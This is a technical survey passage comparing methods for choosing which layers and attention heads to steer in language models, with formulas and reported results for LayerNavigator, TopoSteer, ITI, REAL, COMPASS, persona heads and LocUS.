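The formulas below follow the account in Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*. At each layer, one first standardizes every dimension of the activations to mean zero and standard deviation one. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two sides of pair $i$, and $v$ the difference-in-means vector. Discriminability measures how well $v$ separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If $g$ is the gap between the two group means along $v$, and $s^2$ is the average variance within each group along $v$, the published ratio simplifies to

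$$D_\ell = \frac{g^2}{g^2 + 4s^2}$$

Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and $v$:

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\delta_i, v)$$

The final score is $S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell$, and the method steers the $K$ layers with the highest scores. For example, a layer with a gap of 4, a spread $s$ of 1 and a consistency of 0.3 scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Another layer with a gap of 2, the same spread and a consistency of 0.7 scores 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. It ranks higher because a single vector represents its pairs better.

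The extra computation is negligible. Anyone who has built a steering vector at each layer already has the activations, and the score takes only a few dot products per example. The user still has to choose $K$ and the steering strength.

Sun and colleagues report better alignment than existing selection strategies achieve, and argue that steering a single layer brings only limited gains. Nelwan and Wicaksono's test results are more mixed. The table shows the average probability of the trait-consistent answer over the six traits, in percent. The "best singles" columns use the layers with the largest individual effects, chosen using the test answers.

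| Layers steered | Llama, LayerNavigator | Llama, best singles | Aya, LayerNavigator | Aya, best singles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 86.8 | 89.2 |

On Llama, LayerNavigator improved with every added layer but needed three to beat the best single layer. On Aya, it never matched the best single layer, and its three-layer choice left the average unchanged. A real sweep would do somewhat worse than the "best singles" columns because it can't use the test answers. Still, a good single layer can compete with three layers chosen by score.

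Layer-selection methods also need to be compared with random selection. Nguyen and colleagues did this on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, steering one, two or three layers. LayerNavigator beat random selection in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the median advantage was only 0.6 percentage points. Choosing layers by discriminability alone did worse than random selection in 10 of the 15. The consistency term therefore seems to matter, and a layer where a trait is easy to detect is not necessarily a good layer to steer.

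That result is hard to reconcile with *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, which reports that an index called $d'$ reliably identifies the best steering layer. Like $D$, $d'$ measures separation along the steering direction. If $d'$ has its usual definition, $g/s$, then $D = d'^2/(d'^2 + 4)$, and the two measures would rank layers identically on the same activations. The results probably differ because of the models, behaviors or standardization used. Separation is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist layers, but it doesn't replace testing them by steering.

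Nguyen and colleagues propose a score called TopoSteer. They treat the differences $\delta_i$ as points and join them with the shortest possible tree, and a longer tree gives the layer a higher score. They argue that LayerNavigator doesn't account for how widely the differences spread. Their main version beat LayerNavigator in 7 of 15 comparisons, tied once and lost 7. A variant that first rescales every difference to length one won 10, tied once and lost 4. It's odd that this variant did better, since it discards the lengths they emphasize in their argument, and their theory doesn't explain the result.

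W2S-Multi, a layer selector developed by Nelwan and Wicaksono, is trained on measured steering effects. It outperformed TopoSteer in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, averaging 81.3% compared with 78.9%, but took about twice as long to run (15.9 minutes compared with 8.4). If a few hundred labeled prompts are available, measuring the effect of steering seems worth the extra minutes.

### How far the best layer moves

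The best layer can differ greatly between models. For conscientiousness on Qwen2.5 3B, steering at layers 21 to 23, selected by LayerNavigator, gave the trait-consistent answer a probability of 51.6%. Steering at layers 33 to 35, selected by TopoSteer's length-one variant and near the end of the 36-layer model, gave it a probability of 84.9%. On Llama 3 8B, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues tested layers one at a time for the same trait and found that steering at layer 15 helped, early layers had almost no effect, and some layers made the answers worse than no steering.

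Within one model and question format, the same layers seem to work well for related behaviors. Nelwan and Wicaksono trained W2S-Multi on five traits and tested it on the sixth. On Llama, it kept a median of 88% of the improvement it achieved when trained on the tested trait itself. All of these traits came from the same set of yes/no questions, so the result is little evidence about whether layers chosen for, say, conscientiousness would also work for output format.

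Rewording the contrast pairs can change which layer a score selects. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tested automatic attacks that replaced words with synonyms or introduced misspellings while roughly preserving the meaning. The layer that LayerNavigator scored highest moved by up to 17 positions. These edits were deliberately adversarial, and the highest-scoring layer may not be the best one to steer. Still, the result suggests recomputing the scores on a paraphrased set before relying on them.

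The best layer also depends on the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues found that it was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed layer on Llama 2 and 6.5 layers from it on Qwen. Using the best layer for each prompt would have raised steerability by 55% on Llama 2 and 86% on Qwen. Their predictor, a small network that picks a layer from an embedding of the prompt, raised it by 19% and 12%. The predictor also helped when they added text to the system or user message that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. With some of these additions, steering at the fixed layer pushed Qwen in the wrong direction, and using the predicted layer corrected this.

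Prompts may seem to need different layers partly because the trait-consistent answer to the persona questions is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". Nelwan and Wicaksono chose one fixed set of three layers for each answer and used a classifier to predict which answer applied. This matched or beat W2S-Multi in 19 of 24 comparisons. Two well-chosen sets gave most of the practical benefit, although each prompt still did better with its own best layers than with those of another prompt with the same answer.

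### Why middle layers often win

Many studies steer near the middle of the network. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), which ranks layers by probe accuracy, found that middle layers were the most effective. The layers that worked best for Nelwan and Wicaksono also clustered near the middle.

A steering vector from an early layer may contain little of the trait. The two sides of a persona pair share a question and differ only in the final "Yes" or "No". Until attention has brought information from the question to the answer position, the activations there differ only because the answer tokens differ. When the answers are balanced across pairs, these differences cancel and leave almost nothing. Later layers can also counteract an early edit by adding outputs that point the opposite way.

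Little computation remains for a late edit to influence. Ignoring the final normalization, adding $\alpha v$ after the last layer shifts the logits by $\alpha U v$, where $U$ is the unembedding matrix, so each token gets the same bonus or penalty in every context. No attention layers remain to carry the edit to other positions. The edit can therefore make certain words more likely, but it can't change how the model interprets the question.

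Sweeps at one fixed strength can exaggerate the pattern. The blog post *calibrating activation vectors using norm* shows that the residual stream grows longer with depth in four model families. Its relative influence is

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\alpha\,\lVert v_\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}$$

so a vector of length one at strength 5 amounts to 50% of a stream of length 10 but only 5% of a stream of length 100. Unnormalized difference vectors may partly correct for this, since *Steer Like the LLM* found that the change a prompt makes to the activations also grows in later layers. With normalized vectors, a late layer may look ineffective only because the edit was too weak, which is another reason to compare targets over a range of strengths.

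The preference for middle layers is a starting point for a search, and Qwen2.5 3B is a clear exception. But the test on that model scored only the probability of a one-word answer, so it doesn't show that late layers could sustain a trait through a long response. Gadgil and colleagues found that the best layer varied by prompt, from early to late. Neighboring layers can also differ. In *Steer Like the LLM*, layers where a prompt had a broad new effect alternated with layers where it had almost no new effect beyond the first few question tokens.

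### Steering several layers at once

Edits at several layers overlap because the residual stream carries each one forward. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the difference-in-means vectors at an earlier layer $a$ and a later layer $b$, then

$$v_b = v_a + u$$

where $u$ is the average difference in what the layers between them add. Now suppose we add $\alpha v_a$ at layer $a$. If the layers in between respond as they would to a naturally occurring trait, they contribute about $\alpha u$, and the stream reaches layer $b$ already shifted by about $\alpha v_b$. Adding $\alpha v_b$ there doubles the shift. The later vector came from the unsteered model, where none of this shift was present.

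One remedy is to extract the vectors again after each edit. Nguyen and colleagues tried this, choosing each new layer from the activations of the already steered model, which requires one extraction pass per layer. For LayerNavigator with two or three layers, re-extraction improved the result in 6 of 10 comparisons and worsened it in 4. The average gain was only 0.1 points, so the mismatch mattered little in these tests.

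Total strength matters more. For $K$ vectors of equal length with average cosine similarity $c$, the sum is longer than one vector by a factor of

$$\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\,c}$$

Nelwan and Wicaksono measured an average similarity of 0.65 among the vectors from Llama's effective middle layers. Three such vectors add up to 2.6 times the length of one. They also tested dividing the strength by $\sqrt{K}$, but this keeps the total length constant only if the vectors are perpendicular. For these three vectors, the total would still be 1.5 times the length of one.

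Steering the four individually best layers of Llama at full strength lowered the average probability of the trait-consistent answer by 4.0 points and raised perplexity by 143. Steering them at half strength raised the probability by 10.1 points and perplexity by only 3.2. But 915 of the 942 outputs whose perplexity rose by more than 100 came from Llama steered at full strength toward a desire to create allies, so a strength that is safe for one behavior can ruin the text for another.

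Adding layers can also reverse answers without making the text less fluent. A fixed set of layers pushes every prompt in the same way, and on Llama the individually best layers pushed the model toward the trait-consistent answer when it was "Yes" but away from it when it was "No". In 2,400 evaluations across both models and strength settings, steering one such layer turned 12 correct answers wrong. Steering five turned 249 wrong and corrected only 228. These reversals are why the three-layer score for Llama fell in the table above, and a test limited to prompts the model initially got wrong would miss them.

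Steering at more than one layer sometimes helps. Gadgil and colleagues steered at the two or three layers their predictor ranked highest. On multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best with difference-in-means vectors, but one layer worked better with vectors that a trained network generated for each prompt. On open-ended answers about truthfulness and safety, two or three layers generally did better than one.

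It makes sense to add layers one at a time and stop when the gain levels off. Nelwan and Wicaksono automated this by testing successively longer lists of ranked layers for each prompt. Their procedure steered an average of 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya, and kept nearly all the improvement from always steering three layers.

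## Choosing attention heads by what they encode or write

A model has too many attention heads to test in every combination, so most methods for steering them score each head and steer the ones that score highest. The score may measure how well a head's activations reveal a property such as truthfulness, or how strongly the head's output pushes the model toward that property. These two measures often give different heads the highest scores.

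### Probing every head

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this line of work in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted to make LLaMA-7B more truthful, having found that a simple classifier could identify the truth from the model's activations with accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rearranged into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labeled true or false.

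For each pair, they recorded every head's output $z$ at the last token. They then trained one probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs and used its accuracy on the rest as the head's score. Many heads scored close to chance (50%), but the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

Their method, usually called ITI, keeps the most accurate heads (48 of 1,024 in the main experiments) and edits each one at every generated token:

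$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the difference-in-means direction for that head, scaled to length one, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. Multiplying by $\sigma$ makes the push comparable across heads by scaling it to how much each head's activations vary. At $\alpha = 15$, a head with $\sigma = 0.2$ moves by 3, and one with $\sigma = 0.05$ moves by 0.75. The edit is the same for every token, so one can add it to the layer's bias terms in advance and run the model at its normal speed.

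The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model can avoid falsehoods by always replying "I have no comment". The table shows this score as a percentage for LLaMA-7B, with each edit at its own best strength.

| Heads steered | Direction | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 |
| All | Difference in means | 35.4 |
| Most accurate | Random | 31.2 |
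| Most accurate | The probe's own weights | 34.8 |
| Most accurate | Difference in means | 42.3 |

Steering the selected heads beat steering all of them by 6.9 points. The comparison doesn't include an equal number of random heads, so it shows that steering fewer heads helped, but not that probe accuracy is a good way to choose them. The fourth row gives a reason for caution about probes in general. Steering along the probe's weights, the direction it learned for telling true answers from false ones, achieved only about a third of the improvement.

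On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the score from 32.5 to 65.1. On LLaMA-7B, with 5% of the questions available as training data, worked examples in the prompt did better than ITI (49.5 against 43.5), and using both gave 51.4. The edit also transferred to a multiple-choice version of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where it raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% without further tuning.

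### Training a better detector

A head can serve several functions at once, and a linear probe may miss a property that the head's activations mix with others. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probe with a more flexible classifier. It uses an autoencoder for each head, a network trained to compress an activation and then reconstruct it. The compressed version is a sequence of codes, by default eight, drawn from a codebook of 32. A second training objective pulls examples with the same label together and pushes examples with different labels apart.

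Two small networks then learn which code sequences are typical of truthful and untruthful answers. For an answer $x$, the head's evidence is the log-likelihood ratio

$$r(x) = \log p_+(x) - \log p_-(x)$$

The head's score is the probability that a randomly chosen truthful answer has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen untruthful one. A score of 0.5 means the head does no better than chance at telling them apart, and a score of 1 means it separates them perfectly. REAL steers the top 48 heads with ITI's vectors, but steers heads with lower scores less strongly.

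Zhan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 20% over ITI on truthfulness, with a maximum of 81.5%. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

| Model | No steering | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
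| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

The 81.5% figure comes from the last row, where ITI made the model much worse and REAL gained 4.2 points over no steering. Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on the newer models because those models share keys and values among several heads.

Part of the gain comes from the adjusted strengths. With 48 heads on Llama 2 7B Chat and the best strength for each method, ITI reached 35.2%, REAL with equal strengths reached 38.1%, and the full version of REAL reached 42.8%. Choosing different heads therefore added about 3 points, and adjusting their strengths added nearly 5 more. The choice of heads mattered more when fewer were steered. With ten heads, REAL at equal strengths scored 37.6% and ITI scored 31.4%. The two methods are identical when all 1,024 heads are steered at equal strength, and accuracy then fell to 17.8%, well below that of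 the unsteered model.

Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads trained in sequence, though they can be trained in parallel. Even with this extra training, REAL still ranks heads by how well their activations separate two kinds of answer. The training improves the detector, but REAL doesn't check whether the head uses the information detected.

### Why a good detector can be a poor target

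A probe reads the head's raw output $z$, before the output matrix $W$ converts it for the residual stream. If we move $z$ along a direction $\theta$, the direct effect on the score of token $y$ is

$$r_y \cdot W\theta$$

per unit of movement, where $r_y$ is the token's unembedding vector. Neither $W$ nor $r_y$ appears anywhere in the probe.

Suppose head A's activations on true and false answers form two bell curves whose centers are four standard deviations apart, so a probe can classify about 98% of them correctly. Head B's curves are only one standard deviation apart, which limits accuracy to about 69%. Ranking the heads by probe accuracy would put A far ahead. But if a push of one standard deviation changes the relevant token's score by 0.05 through A and by 0.8 through B, B is the better target because its effect is 16 times as large.

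Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to a head's influence. For each type of vulnerability, *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) ranked heads by how accurately probes on their activations separated secure code from vulnerable code, then measured the effect of disabling each of the top 256. Within this group, rank and effect were almost uncorrelated (−0.07 to 0.02). The most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th, so keeping only the top 48 would have missed it for every vulnerability type. Probe accuracy could still be useful for a first cut, because the comparison left out heads with less accurate probes.

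*ChainSearch* (2026) provides a similar but weaker example for reasoning. On its synthetic problems, steering the heads that best separated correct from incorrect reasoning had no consistent advantage over steering random heads. But the steering directions brought no consistent benefit, and reversing them made no consistent difference, so we can't learn much from this comparison about which heads to steer.

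### Scoring heads by their push on the first word

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, got much better results on mathematical reasoning by scoring what heads write. They asked a model to answer mathematics problems without any working and graded the answers. For each head, they computed a difference-in-means direction between problems the model got right and those it got wrong, using the last prompt token.

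They then compared how the two groups of answers began. Let $\Delta p_y$ be the share of correct answers that start with token $y$ minus the share of incorrect answers that do. A head's score is

$$s = \sum_y \Delta p_y \; r_y \cdot (W \sigma \theta)$$

This is direct logit attribution applied to the planned edit instead of the head's existing output. Suppose "To" opens 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, while "\$" opens 20% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. Subtracting the incorrect share from the correct share gives "To" a weight of 0.4 and "\$" a weight of -0.4. An edit that raises the score of "To" by 2 and lowers that of "\$" by 1 then gets $0.4 \times 2 + (-0.4) \times (-1) = 1.2$.

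The score leaves out what later layers do to the edit, so it can't reliably compare heads at different depths. Dutta and colleagues restrict the search to a band of late layers and steer the eight highest-scoring heads there. In Llama 3.1 8B, that band was only the final layer. The table gives accuracy in percent. ITI also steered eight heads in this comparison, along the same kind of direction.

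| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | ITI | COMPASS | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 | 96.1 |

Choosing heads by probe accuracy lowered performance in three of these four cases, while COMPASS improved it in all four. COMPASS also used 20% to 70% fewer tokens than the step-by-step prompt across the benchmarks.

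The researchers tested their choice of heads directly on MATH-500. Llama scored 40.8% without steering, 45.0% with the selected heads, and 41.1% with eight random heads from the same layer. Adding a random direction to the selected heads gave 39.7%. These controls support the choice of heads and direction, but the 4.2-point gain is only 21 problems out of 500. Running the controls on GSM8K would have been more convincing because the gains are much larger there. Steering a single head raised Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and reversing the direction in all eight heads lowered it to 46.8%.

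The edit seems to control something narrower than "reasoning". When the model is prompted to answer directly, its correct answers tend to begin with "To", as in "To find the total milk collected, we need to calculate". Steering makes that opening more likely, and the model then works through the problem despite the prompt. Its average answer on GSM8K grew from 93 to 143 tokens. In the final layer, an added vector works much like a fixed bonus for certain words, so a useful comparison would be to start every answer with "To" without changing the activations.

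Scoring heads by what they write also works in a quite different task. In the instruction-hierarchy experiments, Zeng and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find the heads that favored the user's message over the system's. Steering only the heads that this score rejected worked worse than steering a random half of all heads, and in some settings worse than no steering. A gradient-based score that also counts indirect effects through later layers performed about the same as the simpler direct score.

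### Finding persona heads by geometry

A persona affects much more than the first word of an answer and may not correspond to any particular vocabulary. Izawa and colleagues therefore looked for where the persona enters the residual stream, without using output tokens.

The researchers computed a persona vector at the input and output of every attention block and MLP, then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors at different depths. The vector's direction in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at one attention block (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B), and stayed almost constant after that. A sharp turn means that the block adds a large vector pointing away from the existing direction. To rule out a general change in processing at that depth, they ran the same analysis on activations from ordinary questions. Llama showed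 no sharp turn at layer 14, but Qwen showed a weaker version of the pattern.

They confirmed the location by steering each block's output separately under a neutral system prompt. Only steering the identified attention blocks amplified the personas substantially, and steering MLP outputs had little effect. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, for which layer 19 worked best.

The next step divides the block's persona vector among its heads. Let $v_i$ be the difference in means for head $i$ after its output matrix, and $v = \sum_i v_i$ the total for the block. The head's contribution score is

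$$s_i = v_i \cdot v$$

These scores add up to $\lVert v \rVert^2$, so we can read each one as a share of the total. Suppose three heads contribute $(3, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which sum to $(4, 0)$. Their scores are 12, 8 and −4, or 75%, 50% and −25% of 16. The negative score means that the third head works against the persona.

In each model, the same three heads stood out for every persona: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen's layer 20, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Cosine similarity picked out the same heads, so large vectors do not explain the ranking. Steering heads one at a time showed that higher-scoring heads tended to have larger effects, although the strongest head varied with the persona. This test compares the scores with the results of actual edits, a check that the truthfulness probes lacked.

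The researchers also tested this claim by removing heads. While a system prompt asked for a persona, they set the outputs of high-scoring heads in Qwen's layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, one after another. The persona faded quickly, but coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Removing random heads did not have this effect, nor did removing high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18, where steering had done little. Three heads in one layer are enough to steer a persona, but this experiment removed many more, so it does not show that the model produces personas with those three alone.

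### How well three heads steer

Izawa and colleagues then compared five places to add the vector, all in the chosen layer. They measured each place by the average trait score it could reach at judged coherence levels of 80 or more. These are the results for making Qwen humorous.

| Place | Score |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
| Output of the whole attention block | 28.9 |
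| Three persona heads | 60.7 |
| Persona heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 |

Editing the three heads scored more than twice as high as either edit to the residual stream. The last row also includes heads that work against the persona, to test whether they help keep the text coherent. Adding them made the tradeoff worse.

Izawa and colleagues tested six personas, amplifying each from a neutral prompt and suppressing each under a persona prompt, for 12 conditions per model. Editing three heads ranked first in 11 of the 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 on Llama. (For hallucination in Qwen, these were heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19.) On Llama, it fell short only when amplifying the three harmful personas, which were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, editing the residual stream just after attention scored 56.3, while editing the heads scored 38.5. In both models, amplifying harmful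 personas through the heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than editing the stream did. The researchers conclude that harmful behavior involves more than style and draws on wider circuits.

The comparison may slightly favor the heads, because the researchers chose the layer where attention edits worked best. Their earlier experiments had steered Llama's residual stream at layer 16, following previous work, and a residual-stream edit at its own best layer might have done somewhat better. The choice of layer seems unlikely to account for the gap in the table, particularly on Qwen, where both experiments used layer 20 for humor.

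The pattern was less concentrated in larger models. Gemma 3 12B had no single turning point, and steering the attention output worked in at least six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the effective layers were 27, 32 and 39, and the best one depended on the persona. Both models had heads with high scores for every persona, but in the Qwen model the scores only partly matched the effects of steering. The researchers suggest that a larger model can spread a function over more layers, but these two models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the reason. Applying the method to a large model will probably require testing several layers.

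### Matching heads to words

Tallini and colleagues' method, LocUS, looks for heads whose outputs resemble particular words. It starts with the roughly 140 words whose frequency differs most between examples with and without a given property, and represents each word by its unembedding vector, the direction that raises the word's score.

For each head, LocUS takes its outputs on a set of examples and tries to rebuild them from up to 50 of these word directions. The algorithm has to choose one set of words for all the examples, though it can combine them in different proportions each time. If $Y$ holds the head's outputs and $\hat{Y}$ the reconstructions, the head's score is the fraction of the output that the words account for:

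$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - \hat{Y}\rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

LocUS keeps every head that scores more than two standard deviations above the model's average. This threshold sets the number of heads, which ranged from 32 to 49 out of roughly a thousand. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about 23 would pass, so a small group of heads does stand out.

The scores are low in absolute terms, and a high-scoring head does not always match the intended property. For movie reviews on DeepSeek-7B, the top head scored 0.111, and its first words were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which relate to the topic rather than sentiment. The next head's words, "really", "terrible", "quite", "great" and "wonderful", look much more like sentiment. Users can see the words and delete irrelevant ones before choosing heads, which is not possible with a probe.

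LocUS also restricts the edit to a subspace of each selected head's output. Ignoring normalization, the direction $W^\top r_y$ in a head's raw output corresponds to raising the score of word $y$. LocUS projects the difference-in-means vector onto 20 such directions, out of the head's 128 dimensions, and discards the rest. The whole edit then has less than 1% of the degrees of freedom of an edit to the full residual stream at every layer.

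Tallini and colleagues tested three models on three tasks: reducing toxic output, turning movie reviews negative, and suppressing sycophancy. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs, the percentage of positive reviews, and a judge's sycophancy score from 0 to 100. Lower is better on all three. "Every layer" is a difference-in-means edit to the residual stream, and "persona heads" is Izawa and colleagues' method.

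| Task and model | No steering | Every layer | ITI | Persona heads | LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 23.7 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek-7B | 24.1 | 4.2 | 33.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Toxicity, Llama 8B | 13.2 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| Sentiment, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 25.4 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 0.9 |
| Sentiment, DeepSeek-7B | 65.8 | 36.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 0.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama 8B | 67.5 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
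| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek-7B | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 14.9 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

LocUS beat both the every-layer edit and ITI in eight of the nine combinations of model and property. No method worked on the ninth, sycophancy on Llama. ITI steered the same number of heads as LocUS, yet it made two of the three models more toxic. Tallini and colleagues attribute this to the difference between detecting a property and writing it. Probes could detect each property in many heads, but only a few heads wrote strongly in the direction of the relevant words.

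That explanation fits the evidence from code and mathematics, but ITI and LocUS also differ in how they set steering strengths and whether they confine the edit. The ablation helps separate these factors.

| Task and model | Every layer | Selected heads, full vector | Selected heads, confined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 6.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Sentiment, DeepSeek-7B | 36.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
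| Sentiment, Llama 8B | 31.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 61.5 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek-7B | 41.5 | 31.5 | 14.9 |

Selecting heads alone beat the every-layer edit in all nine cells, and Tallini and colleagues credit it with most of the gain. That is clearly right for sentiment, but for sycophancy on Mistral and DeepSeek, confining the vector contributed more than selecting the heads. The ablation also does not test an equal number of random heads, so some of the gain credited to selection may come from concentrating a strong edit in a few places.

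On a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, LocUS selected about 3% of the 6,080 heads and again beat the every-layer edit on all three tasks. The difference was largest on sentiment, where LocUS reduced positive reviews from 65.2% to 0.9%, while the every-layer edit reduced them to 38.7%. The main limitation is that the property has to show in the choice of words, so LocUS might have nothing to match for a behavior such as withholding relevant facts.

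### The cost in fluency

LocUS left MMLU scores almost unchanged but usually raised perplexity more than the other methods did. The clearest case is sycophancy on DeepSeek-7B, where LocUS cut the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9 but raised perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4. The every-layer edit and ITI each raised perplexity only to 11.4.

Tallini and colleagues chose the steering strength with the best result on the target behavior, provided that perplexity no more than doubled and the MMLU score stayed at or above 99% of its original value. Under this rule, a method that can get a stronger effect from extra perplexity will use most of the allowed increase. The large gap in sycophancy therefore comes partly from a better choice of heads and partly from tolerating more damage to the model.

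Toxicity on Mistral is a fairer comparison because LocUS and the every-layer edit had the same perplexity, 8.2. LocUS left 2.0% of outputs toxic, compared with 6.0% for the every-layer edit. Selecting heads without confining the vector cut toxicity further, to 0.3%, but raised perplexity to 13.0, so confining the vector preserved fluency, at least in this case.

### Are three persona heads too few?

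Izawa and colleagues found that steering a few heads in one layer controlled personas better than broader edits did. Tallini and colleagues found that the same method steered too weakly in almost every case. The disagreement could come partly from the tasks, since Tallini and colleagues tested toxicity and movie sentiment rather than personas. But both teams also tried to suppress sycophancy in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Izawa and colleagues scored 91.5 out of 100 for suppression by steering the persona heads, while Tallini and colleagues only reduced sycophancy from 80.9 to 80.2.

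The choice of heads is probably not the main reason the two studies disagree. In the second study, no difference-in-means edit reduced sycophancy on Llama by even one point, whether it covered three dozen heads or every layer, which suggests a problem with the vectors. The two teams built their vectors by averaging activations over different token positions, and a poor choice of position can make a vector ineffective.

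Steering strength is another likely factor. Tallini and colleagues tested the persona heads only at the published strengths, which end at 14, while Izawa and colleagues had gone higher whenever a trait was still increasing. In the sycophancy and sentiment tests, steering the persona heads raised perplexity by at most 0.1, as expected if the edit had barely begun to take effect. It is therefore safer to conclude that the steering was too weak at these strengths than that it used too few heads.

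The two studies also checked for damage differently. Izawa's team had a judge read the steered answers for coherence, having found that standard benchmarks can miss a collapse in coherence. Tallini's team used MMLU and the steered model's perplexity on the openings of Wikipedia articles, neither of which is measured on the steered answers themselves. A garbled answer would probably get a low sycophancy score, and a classifier might well count it as non-toxic. Some of LocUS's advantage could therefore come from broken text, most plausibly in the DeepSeek sycophancy results, where perplexity nearly doubled.

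A direct comparison would build the vectors the same way for both sets of heads, raise the steering strength until a judge rated the answers from both sets equally coherent, and then measure the behavior. Without that comparison, LocUS has better evidence for properties that show in vocabulary, such as toxicity and sentiment. The geometric method has better evidence for personas, because its results come from answers that a judge also found coherent.

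## Choosing attention heads by their causal effect

Causal selection scores an attention head by altering its output, rerunning the model and measuring how the model's answer changes. Probes and direct logit attribution score a head without altering it or rerunning the model.

The extra work is worthwhile because, as the probing results showed, a head can encode a property without influencing the model's output. Any head that attends to the word "verse" in a prompt can pick up some information about it, even if later layers don't use what the head writes.

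### Patching a head

Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another run. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate it with antonyms. Given the prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", a model answers "Dirty". Changing the example words to "House → Cold, Eagle → Small" removes the antonym pattern. The researchers save a head's average output on intact prompts, insert it while the model reads a scrambled prompt, and record how much the probability of "Dirty" rises. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) averaged this effect over many tasks and selected the ten heads in GPT-J with the highest averages.

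This works when there is a single correct token, which a poem doesn't have. Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), the method of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, therefore scores whole responses:

1. Give the model "Talk in prose. What is time?" and save its answer, which begins "Time is the unstoppable flow of events".
2. Give it "Talk in verse. What is time?" and save both the answer, which begins "River without end", and the output of every attention head.
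3. Return to the prose prompt and replace one head's output with its value from the verse run.
4. With the replacement in place, calculate the log-probability of each saved answer.
5. Repeat this for every head and every pair of prompts, then rank the heads by their average score.

In step 4, the model only assigns probabilities to two fixed texts, so no judge has to read thousands of generated answers.

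Let $x$ be the prose prompt, $r^-$ the prose answer and $r^+$ the verse answer. If $z$ is the head's output on the prose prompt and $z^+$ its output on the verse prompt, the score, called the indirect effect, is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \log \pi(r^+ \mid x,\, z \leftarrow z^+) - \log \pi(r^- \mid x,\, z \leftarrow z^+)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a full response. Suppose the unpatched model gives the verse answer a log-probability of −210 and the prose answer −90, a difference of −120. Patching head A changes these to −204 and −92, a difference of −112. Patching head B changes them to −209 and −90, a difference of −119. Head A has moved the model 8 units toward verse and head B has moved it 1. The formula doesn't subtract the original −120, but that number is the same for every head, so the ranking comes out the same.

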